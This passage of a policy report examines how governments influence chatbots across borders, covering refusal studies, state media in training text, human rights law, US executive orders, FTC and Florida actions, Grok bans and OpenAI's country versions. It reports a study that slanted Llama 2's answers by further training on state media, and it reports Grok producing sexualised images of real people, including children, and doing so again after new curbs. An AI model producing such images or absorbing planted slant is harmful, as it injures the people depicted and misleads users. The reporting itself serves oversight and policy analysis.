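The choice of countries probably matters too. The comparison by Yadav and colleagues left out Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, which had some of the highest refusal rates in the Board's study. Their prompts were also more provocative. One asked for a plan to help American protesters regroup if police arrested their leaders. A model may refuse a request like that whatever the country, which would hide smaller differences between countries. The models they tested were also older, and two were small.

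Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured. Together they support the claim that companies' general choices about caution explain much of the variation in refusals, and that some models are also stricter about particular authoritarian states. The paired requests in the study by Liu and colleagues are still the best evidence for this extra strictness, at least about China, and American models showed it too.

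Yadav and colleagues also asked the models whether they could answer questions about the topic of each prompt. On this milder question, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7%. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king may therefore still explain section 112, so its refusal does not necessarily deprive the user of information.

### Slanted text in other languages

The Board tested in English, so its test did not cover another way a government can influence a model abroad. Waight and colleagues studied the effect of having a lot of state media in a language's training text. In an open collection of web text, they found that 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, matched material from state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

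They then tested whether such text could change a model by giving Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, additional training on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over into other languages, most strongly those with similar writing systems.

This experiment is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, because the researchers controlled the training. Their evidence from other countries is weaker because it is a correlation. Across 37 countries, commercial models answering in a country's own language were more favourable about its government where the media were less free. This fits the Chinese experiment, but other differences between languages could contribute to it.

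In an example Tang gives from this research, ChatGPT answered in English that people do not generally consider China a democracy, but answered in Chinese that this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. A ministry that controls its country's newspapers for domestic reasons may change foreign models by accident, though governments now have a reason to try it on purpose.

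Caution about risky requests seems to explain the English refusals better than state media, which probably explain little of what the Board saw in English. If propaganda had shaped those answers, the models should have praised restrictive governments, but most were less willing to recommend supporting them. Slanted text seems a better explanation for the more flattering answers in other languages. A Thai speaker in Bangkok might find that a model refuses to write a flyer for her and also describes the monarchy more kindly when she asks about it. None of these studies tested that combination.

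### Human rights law as a common minimum

The Board judges models by international human rights law, as it judges Meta's decisions, and does not think a model should follow whichever national law applies. It relies mainly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities to be incompatible with it.

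The covenant binds states, so the Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to apply it to companies. Under Principle 23, a company should obey the law wherever it operates. When that law conflicts with human rights, the company should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011, but they are not legally binding.

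The Thai flyer is therefore an easy case for a user in Leeds, because British law allows it and Article 19 protects it. The Thai student in Berlin should get her satirical poem for much the same reasons. A user in Bangkok is harder to help. Principle 23 gives the developer a reason to comply with section 112 as narrowly as possible, but does not require breaking it. The developer could wait for a formal order, refuse only in Thailand and tell the user which law required the refusal. The Board points out that social media companies already block some posts only in the country where they are illegal.

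The covenant also has a better claim to represent users worldwide than one country's statute does. The Kenyan farmer has no say over an act of Congress, but Kenya joined the covenant in 1972. Her consent is indirect, since diplomats negotiated the text and few voters anywhere have been asked about it, but at least the treaty is not the law of the developer's home country alone.

One objection is that Article 19 gives nobody a right to have someone else write for them. A printer who turns down a job has not censored the customer, and a company may have its own reasons for keeping its product out of politics. This is a good argument for one chatbot among many, but it is weaker when the same model runs inside thousands of other companies' products, whose users cannot see where a refusal came from. It also does not excuse uneven treatment, since a company that prefers to stay out of politics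 should decline the flyer against Trump as well.

### Where the covenant gives no clear answer

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not signed it. The covenant therefore does not bind two of the five restrictive states in the Board's study, including the one that drew the most refusals. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect internationally recognised rights everywhere, whatever the local government has ratified, which partly addresses this gap. But a developer that applies Article 19 in Saudi Arabia cannot claim that the country agreed to it. It has to argue that the right is universal, or that Saudi citizens had no real say in the national law either. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rests on the state's consent, which a developer can cite in Kenya.

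States that join can also make reservations, which exclude or limit particular duties. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 on the condition that Article 20 would not restrict speech its constitution protects. A developer that applied the full covenant to American users would hold them to a rule their country had refused to accept. If it honoured every reservation instead, it would again need different rules for different countries.

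Thailand made no reservation to Article 19 when it joined in 1996, so reservations do not explain why it still prosecutes people under section 112. The Human Rights Committee has criticised the law but cannot make Thailand repeal it.

The covenant can be read in more than one way on some subjects. In 1996 the Committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill people. In 2011 it declared that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. Germany still bans Holocaust denial and defends the ban as a protection against hatred. A developer looking to human rights law for a rule on Holocaust denial can find respectable authority on both sides. The term "public morals" is vaguer still, and countries that agree on political speech may disagree completely about sexual content.

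The covenant also offers little guidance when a user asks a model for its opinion. It protects people's right to hold and express opinions, but it does not determine whether a chatbot should say that a president has done a good job. The Board does not condemn the models that declined to answer such questions, but it demands that a company with clear preferences for or against certain governments disclose those preferences.

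Human rights law therefore works well as a minimum standard for protecting criticism of rulers, where the treaty is fairly clear and the worst national laws plainly conflict with it. It cannot replace national law or company judgment on hate speech, sexual content or the many requests that no treaty covers.

### Secret requests from governments

To follow Principle 23, a company must respond well when a government asks it to restrict its model. Outsiders can hardly judge whether it does, because they seldom learn of these requests. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, describes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* how the Board tried to learn about them. It sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the United Kingdom, and one each in Germany and South Africa.

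The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' answers from AI companies. It also asked whether they had told companies to produce or withhold particular information, or to promote or avoid particular views. All the agencies except South Africa's communications department replied formally, but none supplied the information the Board had requested.

Most replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that answering would cost too much, and did not respond when the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information, and cited national security and criminal investigations among its reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing exemptions for commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal.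 Its use of those exemptions suggests that it had dealings with AI companies, but it did not disclose what they were.

These replies do not show that governments are secretly changing chatbots' answers, because an agency that reports having no records may have made no requests. The Board also sent requests only to countries with workable freedom of information laws, which excluded the governments it had classed as restrictive. China publishes many of the rules its models must follow, but if Thai or Saudi officials have asked a foreign developer to limit its model's political criticism, neither the Board's test nor its information requests would reveal it.

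Companies disclose only a little more. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish the number of government demands for user data, how many they complied with and how many accounts were involved. OpenAI also has a public policy on requests to restrict content, under which it considers the effect on human rights and may tell users about a request unless the law forbids it. But counts of demands for user data do not show whether a government has asked for a change in what a model says. The Board wants companies to disclose such requests at every stage, including training, where a change could reach users in every country.

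Demands for user data can also discourage people from asking for political material. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child safety case in which the authorities had some of a suspect's ChatGPT prompts and sought the identity of the person who wrote them. Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited, but warns that other authorities could misuse the technique. Thai police could try to use it to identify someone who had asked for a satire of the king, and a user in Bangkok who knew this might never ask for one, even if the model would write it.

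## United States rules on what chatbots say

The United States has more legal power over most leading developers than any other country does, because their headquarters, staff and money are there. It has few rules on what a chatbot may say about a king or a president, since the First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Since 2025, however, the federal government has tried to influence chatbots' answers through its power as a customer, and federal and state authorities have tried to do so through laws against misleading consumers.

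### Models for federal agencies

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be ideologically neutral and to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

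The order binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the federal government has no obligations under it. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a critical summary, explains the contract terms. A vendor that breaks the order's principles gets time to fix the violation. If it fails to do so and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the model. Vendors can show neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and do not have to share a model's parameters. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that national security systems may be exempt.

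The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model and give users a way to report bad answers. Unlike the Chinese standard, which has a 90% threshold, the guidance sets no minimum score, so much depends on how each agency judges neutrality.

There is little public evidence that the order changed any model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 and Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models that June, both before the order and mainly for security reasons. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refused less often when handling classified material, which shows that a developer will give a large customer a model that behaves differently.

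In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of political bias in their general models, which people use worldwide. The timing is consistent with the order having influenced them, but both companies had worked on political bias before it. If the order did influence them, it probably affected users outside the United States as well as US officials.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

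The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A second executive order, from December 2025, required the FTC to explain when this ban overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The FTC published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July. Comments closed on 31 July, and the draft had no effective date at the end of August. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the existing law, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

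The FTC reasons that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to answer accurately. Consumers reasonably rely on that promise, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model towards some other goal. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory covers intentional steering but not ordinary mistakes. It could apply to a business that adapts another company's model as well as to the original developer. It probably wouldn't cover the uneven refusals that the Oversight Board found, since the Board suspected many were accidental.

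Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the draft's legal argument concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models say. Under the draft, a company may sell a left-wing chatbot if it prominently discloses the slant. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Moriarty, who advised a former head of the FTC, thinks the implied promise is the weak point of the new draft. In a case about International Harvester's tractors, the FTC declined to find deception merely because selling a product might imply that it was reasonably safe. The draft comes close to treating the sale of a chatbot as a promise that it is neutral.

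The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also warns that compliance with a state law is no defence, citing Colorado's AI law as an example. It suggested in its announcement that the law pushes companies to change answers for ideological reasons. Moriarty replies that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling users about any such changes. That seems right, and it leaves the FTC little basis for overriding the state law.

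Some commenters wanted the FTC to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a submission from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticizes the draft for overlooking influence by foreign governments. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on state media from hostile countries. Such a label could help when a chatbot cites a Chinese state newspaper. It would be much harder to apply to the slant that Waight and colleagues studied, because models absorb it in training, leaving no source to label.

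### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable although they knew it could encourage self-harm and violence, state falsehoods and foster addiction in minors. All the claims rest on Florida law, and the state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection statute.

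Florida argues that its courts have authority over OpenAI because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. To establish authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, it adds that the parent publishes the model specification, which governs ChatGPT "in Florida". The specification also governs ChatGPT in other countries, such as Kenya, so courts in many places could use the same reasoning.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop it from prolonging conversations, and restrict its human-like manner, including its use of the first person. He also wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

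OpenAI could confine some of these changes to Florida. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that the company could either change the product nationwide or use location to restrict features in one state. A system prompt for Florida might remove most first-person language, and age checks could apply only there. But a ban on development would affect users everywhere. If a court in Highlands County, Florida, barred OpenAI from building a model, nobody in Nairobi could use it either.

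OpenAI could object that one state may not control business done in another. This argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that in effect regulated pig farms in other states. But an order to stop research in San Francisco would go well beyond restricting what people may sell in Florida.

In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, Walker and Lotz (2026) quote OpenAI's reply that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A federal judge sent the case back to the Florida courts in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, lists the case as under deliberation and the injunction request as the latest event.

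### What the First Amendment protects

American courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups, accept that the federal government may well be entitled to choose which models it buys, but argue that the Federal Trade Commission would violate the First Amendment if it imposed the same preferences on the private market.

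The groups argue that a developer building a model has to decide which answers to reward, so there is no neutral version for the FTC to tell it to restore. They compare these decisions to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and rejected the idea that the government may correct the balance of private speech. The groups add that users have their own right to receive information, even if officials consider it false.

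They also ask readers to imagine an agency that made newspapers carry a warning whenever they put ideology before accuracy. The comparison works well for a chatbot's political opinions but less well for its factual answers, because companies advertise chatbots as tools for finding things out. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties organisation, is more cautious, saying that some uses of AI models are protected speech while others are not.

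Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that misleading commercial claims have no constitutional protection. The FTC has the better argument if a company advertises a model as free of political instructions and then secretly adds some. Its position is much weaker if it has to infer that promise from the nature of chatbots and then decide which answers are distorted, because officials would be judging the politics of a model's answers. The same distinction applies in Florida. The state can probably punish false advertising about safety, but an order on whether ChatGPT may say "I" comes closer to regulating speech.

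Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would protect decisions that a company leaves to an AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

### Users outside the United States

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A teacher in Nairobi therefore cannot challenge an American rule that changes her chatbot's answers under the Constitution, and she could not vote for the officials who made it. She may still benefit from OpenAI's rights. If the company persuades a court that officials may not dictate its model's political answers, that ruling also protects the model she uses.

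The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a developer may adopt the federal government's idea of neutrality to win contracts, and a foreign user has no constitutional complaint if it does. In the 2025 executive order, the government lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. If a developer trained its general model to treat the term with suspicion to please an American agency, the model might serve a South African history student badly.

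The First Amendment also protects a company's freedom to refuse. Congress would have great difficulty requiring Claude or Gemini to write the flyer against the Thai king, so the user in Leeds cannot rely on American free speech law to obtain it.

### Resistance to foreign rules

American officials are much less tolerant when another government's rules affect Americans. On 21 August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act might lead them to censor Americans or weaken Americans' privacy, and that companies might be tempted to apply one policy everywhere to simplify compliance. Censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with such laws, he wrote, could be a deceptive or unfair practice under Section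 5 of the FTC Act.

This threat works against the Brussels effect, because a company that applies a European rule in Ohio now risks an FTC case. The letter did not tell companies to disobey European law in Europe. It does not protect a user in Berlin from German rules, or a user in Nairobi from European or American ones.

Other measures put pressure on foreign rule-makers. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act. Both disputes were mainly about social media and other digital services, but a government that wants to regulate American chatbots now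 has reason to expect similar treatment.

### A map of Kashmir

Indian law shows how the conflict could arise. Under a 1961 statute, publishing a map of India that does not match the official one can bring up to six months in prison. The official map shows all of Jammu and Kashmir as Indian, including areas that Pakistan and China control. (An Indian court might doubt that a chatbot's reply to one person counts as publishing, but a cautious company would assume that it does.)

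Suppose an American developer trains its model to draw India's official borders. A student in Ohio asks for a map of who actually controls each part of Kashmir, and the model shows Gilgit, which Pakistan governs, as Indian-controlled. This fits the FTC's theory well because she asked a factual question, the company advertises accurate answers, nobody told her about India's rule on maps, and the error matters to her because the map is for her coursework.

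The developer could reply that it was only obeying Indian law. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, considers it settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception, including when it steers a model for "compliance reasons". The FTC's draft discusses state laws, not foreign ones, but this reasoning does not depend on which government made the rule.

| What the developer does | Risk in India | Risk in the United States |
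|---|---|---|
| Draws official borders for everyone, without notice | Low | High |
| Draws official borders for everyone, with a prominent notice | Low | Lower for deception, but Ferguson's letter suggests the FTC might still object |
| Draws official borders only for users in India | Low, unless India demands the same map worldwide | Low for users in the United States |
| Declines to draw the map in India and explains why | Low | Low |

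Serving different maps by country would resolve most of the conflict. Google Maps already shows users in India different borders for Kashmir. The developer would have to vary the maps with a filter or a system prompt rather than training.

An undisclosed change in India could still create legal risk in the United States. Since 2006, Section 5 has also covered deception of foreign consumers if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States, and engineers in California would have designed the filter. The FTC is unlikely to sue an American company on behalf of a student in Delhi, particularly under its present leadership, but Section 5 would allow it. A short notice that the map follows Indian law would largely remove this risk. But if the notice also listed who controls each area, it might break another part of the 1961 statute, which punishes some ways of questioning India's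 frontiers.

Separate maps would not help if India insisted on its version everywhere. In 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered Facebook, Google and other companies to remove worldwide any defamatory material about the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev that users had uploaded from India. An American court could refuse to enforce a similar order about maps, but Indian authorities could still act against the developer's staff and money in India. The developer would then have to choose between staying in the Indian market and giving the student in Ohio an accurate map.

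## Grok and blocking by country

The dispute over the map is imaginary, but several governments have pressured xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its chatbot Grok. People can use Grok in its own app or on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, where they can tag Grok's account in a post and get a public reply. Governments that objected to Grok's output could therefore act against X as well as Grok.

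### Turkey's order against 50 posts

In July 2025 Grok gave Turkish users profane answers, some of them about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* attributes these answers to a temporary change in Grok's filters that removed restrictions on sensitive political subjects. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered a block on 50 posts by Grok's account, citing national security and public order. The order was Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Prosecutors also opened an investigation under laws against insulting the president, Atatürk and religious values.

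The court could list the posts because each had its own web address, unlike a chatbot's private answers. But Turkey needed X's help to hide the posts. Connections to X are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is visiting X but not which post she is reading. If X does not withhold a post from users in Turkey, the state's main alternative is to block the whole site, and that threat gives X a good reason to cooperate.

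Hiding 50 posts did not affect what Grok would say next. xAI had to undo the change to the filters to fix that, and it did so, apparently for everyone. Turkey deserves little credit for the fix, because Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler in English that week and xAI had to deal with that anyway.

Turkish courts also issued broader orders, with less effect. Bianet reports that an order banning Grok was never carried out. A later order covered Grok's entire X account, but the account was still accessible from Turkey when IntelliNews published *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*. The underlying model, Grok 4 Fast, still criticised Erdoğan in March 2026 and refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers or limericks, though the Board did not test Grok on X.

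### Sexualised images and the first national blocks

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. At the peak in early January, people used it this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

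On 8 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Two days later, Indonesia blocked Grok, the first country to do so (Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). The communications ministry relied on Article 9 of a 2020 regulation, which requires companies to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*).

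Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, according to the national news agency Bernama. The MCMC wanted technical safeguards against material that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene content. X's replies mostly described how users could report bad images. The MCMC objected that this did not address risks built into the tool, and it restricted Grok but left the rest of X available. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated undressing people in photographs as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

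Blocking a service through local internet providers is the simplest use of jurisdiction to enforce, and it was open to all three governments.

### What X changed on 14 January

X announced two restrictions, which some early news reports treated as one. First, Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, according to the statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Second, X would geoblock the generation of new images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also distinguishes the worldwide block on altered images from the local block on generated ones.

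X did not say whether it had retrained the model, but it acted within days of the first blocks, which suggests that it used filters instead. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that California, where xAI has its headquarters, had also opened an investigation, so it is impossible to credit X's action to one government.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January. In Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026), the regulator says X had confirmed that the required safety measures were in place. Indonesia began restoring access around 1 February, after X sent the ministry a written commitment. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quotes an official who said the restored access was conditional and the ministry could review it at any time.

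A regulator can check that a service is switched off much more easily than it can check a promise about what a model will refuse. Nine reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions, and it still made sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). This is a reason to doubt any assurance that rests on the company's word, though it does not establish what users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could obtain.

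### The British and European investigations

Britain and the EU investigated X without blocking it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

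The Act covers X much better than it covers the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate that service's creation of illegal images. The Act's duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with one another or find through a search, and an image that a chatbot makes privately for one person is usually neither. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI that covers both the development and the use of Grok.

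In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that people using accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this. The problem had little to do with the Grok images, so the fix is weak evidence that the investigation changed the chatbot. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by its 14 October update, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

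The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. According to Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission had no direct power over Grok as an AI system at the time, so it relied on X's failure to assess the risks before building Grok into the network.

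Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had still not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December. The AI Act's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent had taken effect the day before, which gives regulators a more direct way to act against a chatbot. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the EU does not enforce its existing ones.

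| State or event | Legal ground | What the state did or could do | What the company changed | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, July 2025 | National security and public order; laws against insults | Blocked 50 posts; ordered wider bans with little effect | Reversed the change to Grok's filters | Apparently worldwide |
| Indonesia, January 2026 | Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | Blocked Grok for about three weeks | Promised further safeguards in writing | Indonesia at least |
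| Malaysia, January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act, section 233 | Blocked Grok for 12 days | Confirmed further safeguards | Malaysia at least |
| X's announcement, 14 January 2026 | No single law; several states were acting at once | Blocks and investigations | Stopped Grok's account editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| | | | Geoblocked new images of real people in such clothing | Only where illegal |
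| Britain, since January 2026 | Online Safety Act | Can fine X or ask a court to have it blocked | Fixed age checks for pornography on X | Britain at least |
| EU, since January 2026 | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Can fine X up to 6% of turnover | No announced change tied to this case | None |

### Market access as leverage

A state that cannot enforce its laws at a developer's headquarters can still make the developer choose between changing its product and losing customers. Geoblocking makes changing the product much easier, because the developer can satisfy one government and leave what it offers elsewhere the same.

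Suppose a developer makes €10 million a year in profit from one country. Filtering a feature for users there would cost €1 million a year, while withdrawing it worldwide would cost €40 million. If the government threatens a block unless the developer adds the filter, the developer complies and keeps €9 million. If the government demands worldwide withdrawal instead, the developer loses less by accepting the block. Geoblocking therefore gives a modest market real influence over what its own residents see, but very little over what people elsewhere see.

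X's worldwide restriction on editing fits this calculation less well, but X faced several governments and a public scandal at once, so it had far more to lose than the Indonesian or Malaysian market. Many countries also punish sharing intimate images without consent, which made a separate rule for each country less attractive.

The EU has more leverage over X than any of the South-East Asian states does. In an earlier dispute, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue check marks misled users. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that X later proposed changes to end the violations, and the Commission accepted them in July. X still wants the EU's General Court to annul the December decision. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department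 applied in September to support X. A developer's home government can thus help it resist a foreign regulator, though X had already offered to change its service.

Small markets cannot count on similar treatment. If Malawi alone had blocked Grok, it would have cost xAI almost nothing, and Malawians would have lost the service without gaining any safeguards. Indonesia, by contrast, has about 280 million people, and two of its neighbours acted within the same week. Countries with few paying users may need to act together to get a developer's attention.

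### Where a geoblock fails

A website normally estimates a visitor's location from her internet address. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends her traffic through a computer in another country, so the website receives that computer's address. Someone in Malaysia could use a VPN to reach a function that X had switched off there. The extra effort will stop many casual users, but probably not a person determined to humiliate a former partner.

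Images can also spread to other countries after they are made. Suppose a man in a country without a relevant law generates a sexualised picture of a female colleague in Kuala Lumpur and posts it. Geoblocking generation in Malaysia does not stop him, because the block depends on the user's location, not hers. Malaysia could ask X to hide the post from users there, but her clients in Singapore could still see it. For this kind of harm, the affected person's location is a better connecting factor than the user's, but a filter can rarely determine where the person in a photograph lives.

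Political speech is different. If Grok writes a limerick about Erdoğan for someone in Leeds, a reader in Istanbul may see it, but Erdoğan has no comparable claim to stop people outside Turkey from mocking him. A geoblock works as intended when it leaves the limerick available to them.

### People in countries without a law

X tied part of its restriction to local law, so a person's protection depends on the laws her legislature has passed. The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called the measures "not enough" (Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026)), and Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, criticised X for leaving the function on wherever it was legal. RSIS warns that uneven rules may leave vulnerable groups unprotected where safeguards are weakest.

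Even where a law exists, it may have gaps. When X made its announcement, British law already banned sharing an adult's intimate image without consent, but creating one did not become a crime until 6 February. A company that took "where it's illegal" literally could have let British users generate such images for another three weeks. X's lawyers also had to decide which countries' indecency laws cover a picture of someone in a bikini, so the company kept much discretion while appearing to defer to legislators.

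The objection to a worldwide rule is that it would let one state govern everyone else. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it noted that platforms can protect people in Britain without stopping users in other countries from seeing the same content. The objection matters more in Turkey's case, because a worldwide Turkish order about Erdoğan would invite the mutual suppression that Oxman warned of.

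This is a strong reason to geoblock political speech, but a weak one for leaving a tool that undresses strangers available. The woman in the photograph has not consented, and her interest in stopping the image does not depend on whether her country has banned it. A developer can choose to refuse such requests everywhere without submitting to any government's political views. X did roughly this with edited photographs. It argues that newly generated images should be treated differently because some pictures of real people in revealing clothes are harmless, such as a drawing of an Olympic swimmer at a race. But consent would distinguish harmless images from harmful ones much better than national borders do.

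## OpenAI's country versions of ChatGPT

Indonesia and Malaysia got promises of changes to Grok after blocking it, whereas OpenAI is trying to agree on such changes with governments in advance. In its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres and to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" in their own language and suited to their culture. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, sets out how far these versions may differ from the global one. The company argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves, and that many governments want one adapted to their needs, not just translated.

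### What may change and what may not

A local version may use the local language and accent, follow a national curriculum and leave out content that local law forbids. It may not cross the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's Model Spec. In every version, OpenAI rules out help with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using its models for manipulating people or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

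OpenAI makes further promises about the ChatGPT it offers directly to consumers. Localisation may affect an answer's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also point out anything it has added.

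The Model Spec gives more exact rules. Its October 2025 version ranks instructions at five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the root-level rules. OpenAI can change the system-level rules with a message of its own, but business customers and users cannot. The remaining levels are, in descending order, business customers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that the model may drop when the context suggests it.

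The system-level rule "Comply with applicable laws" requires the model to respect local law in local deployments, but only in ways consistent with the red lines. OpenAI has therefore placed its own most important principles above national law, and national law above its customers' wishes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, but mention no change to the rules on local law.

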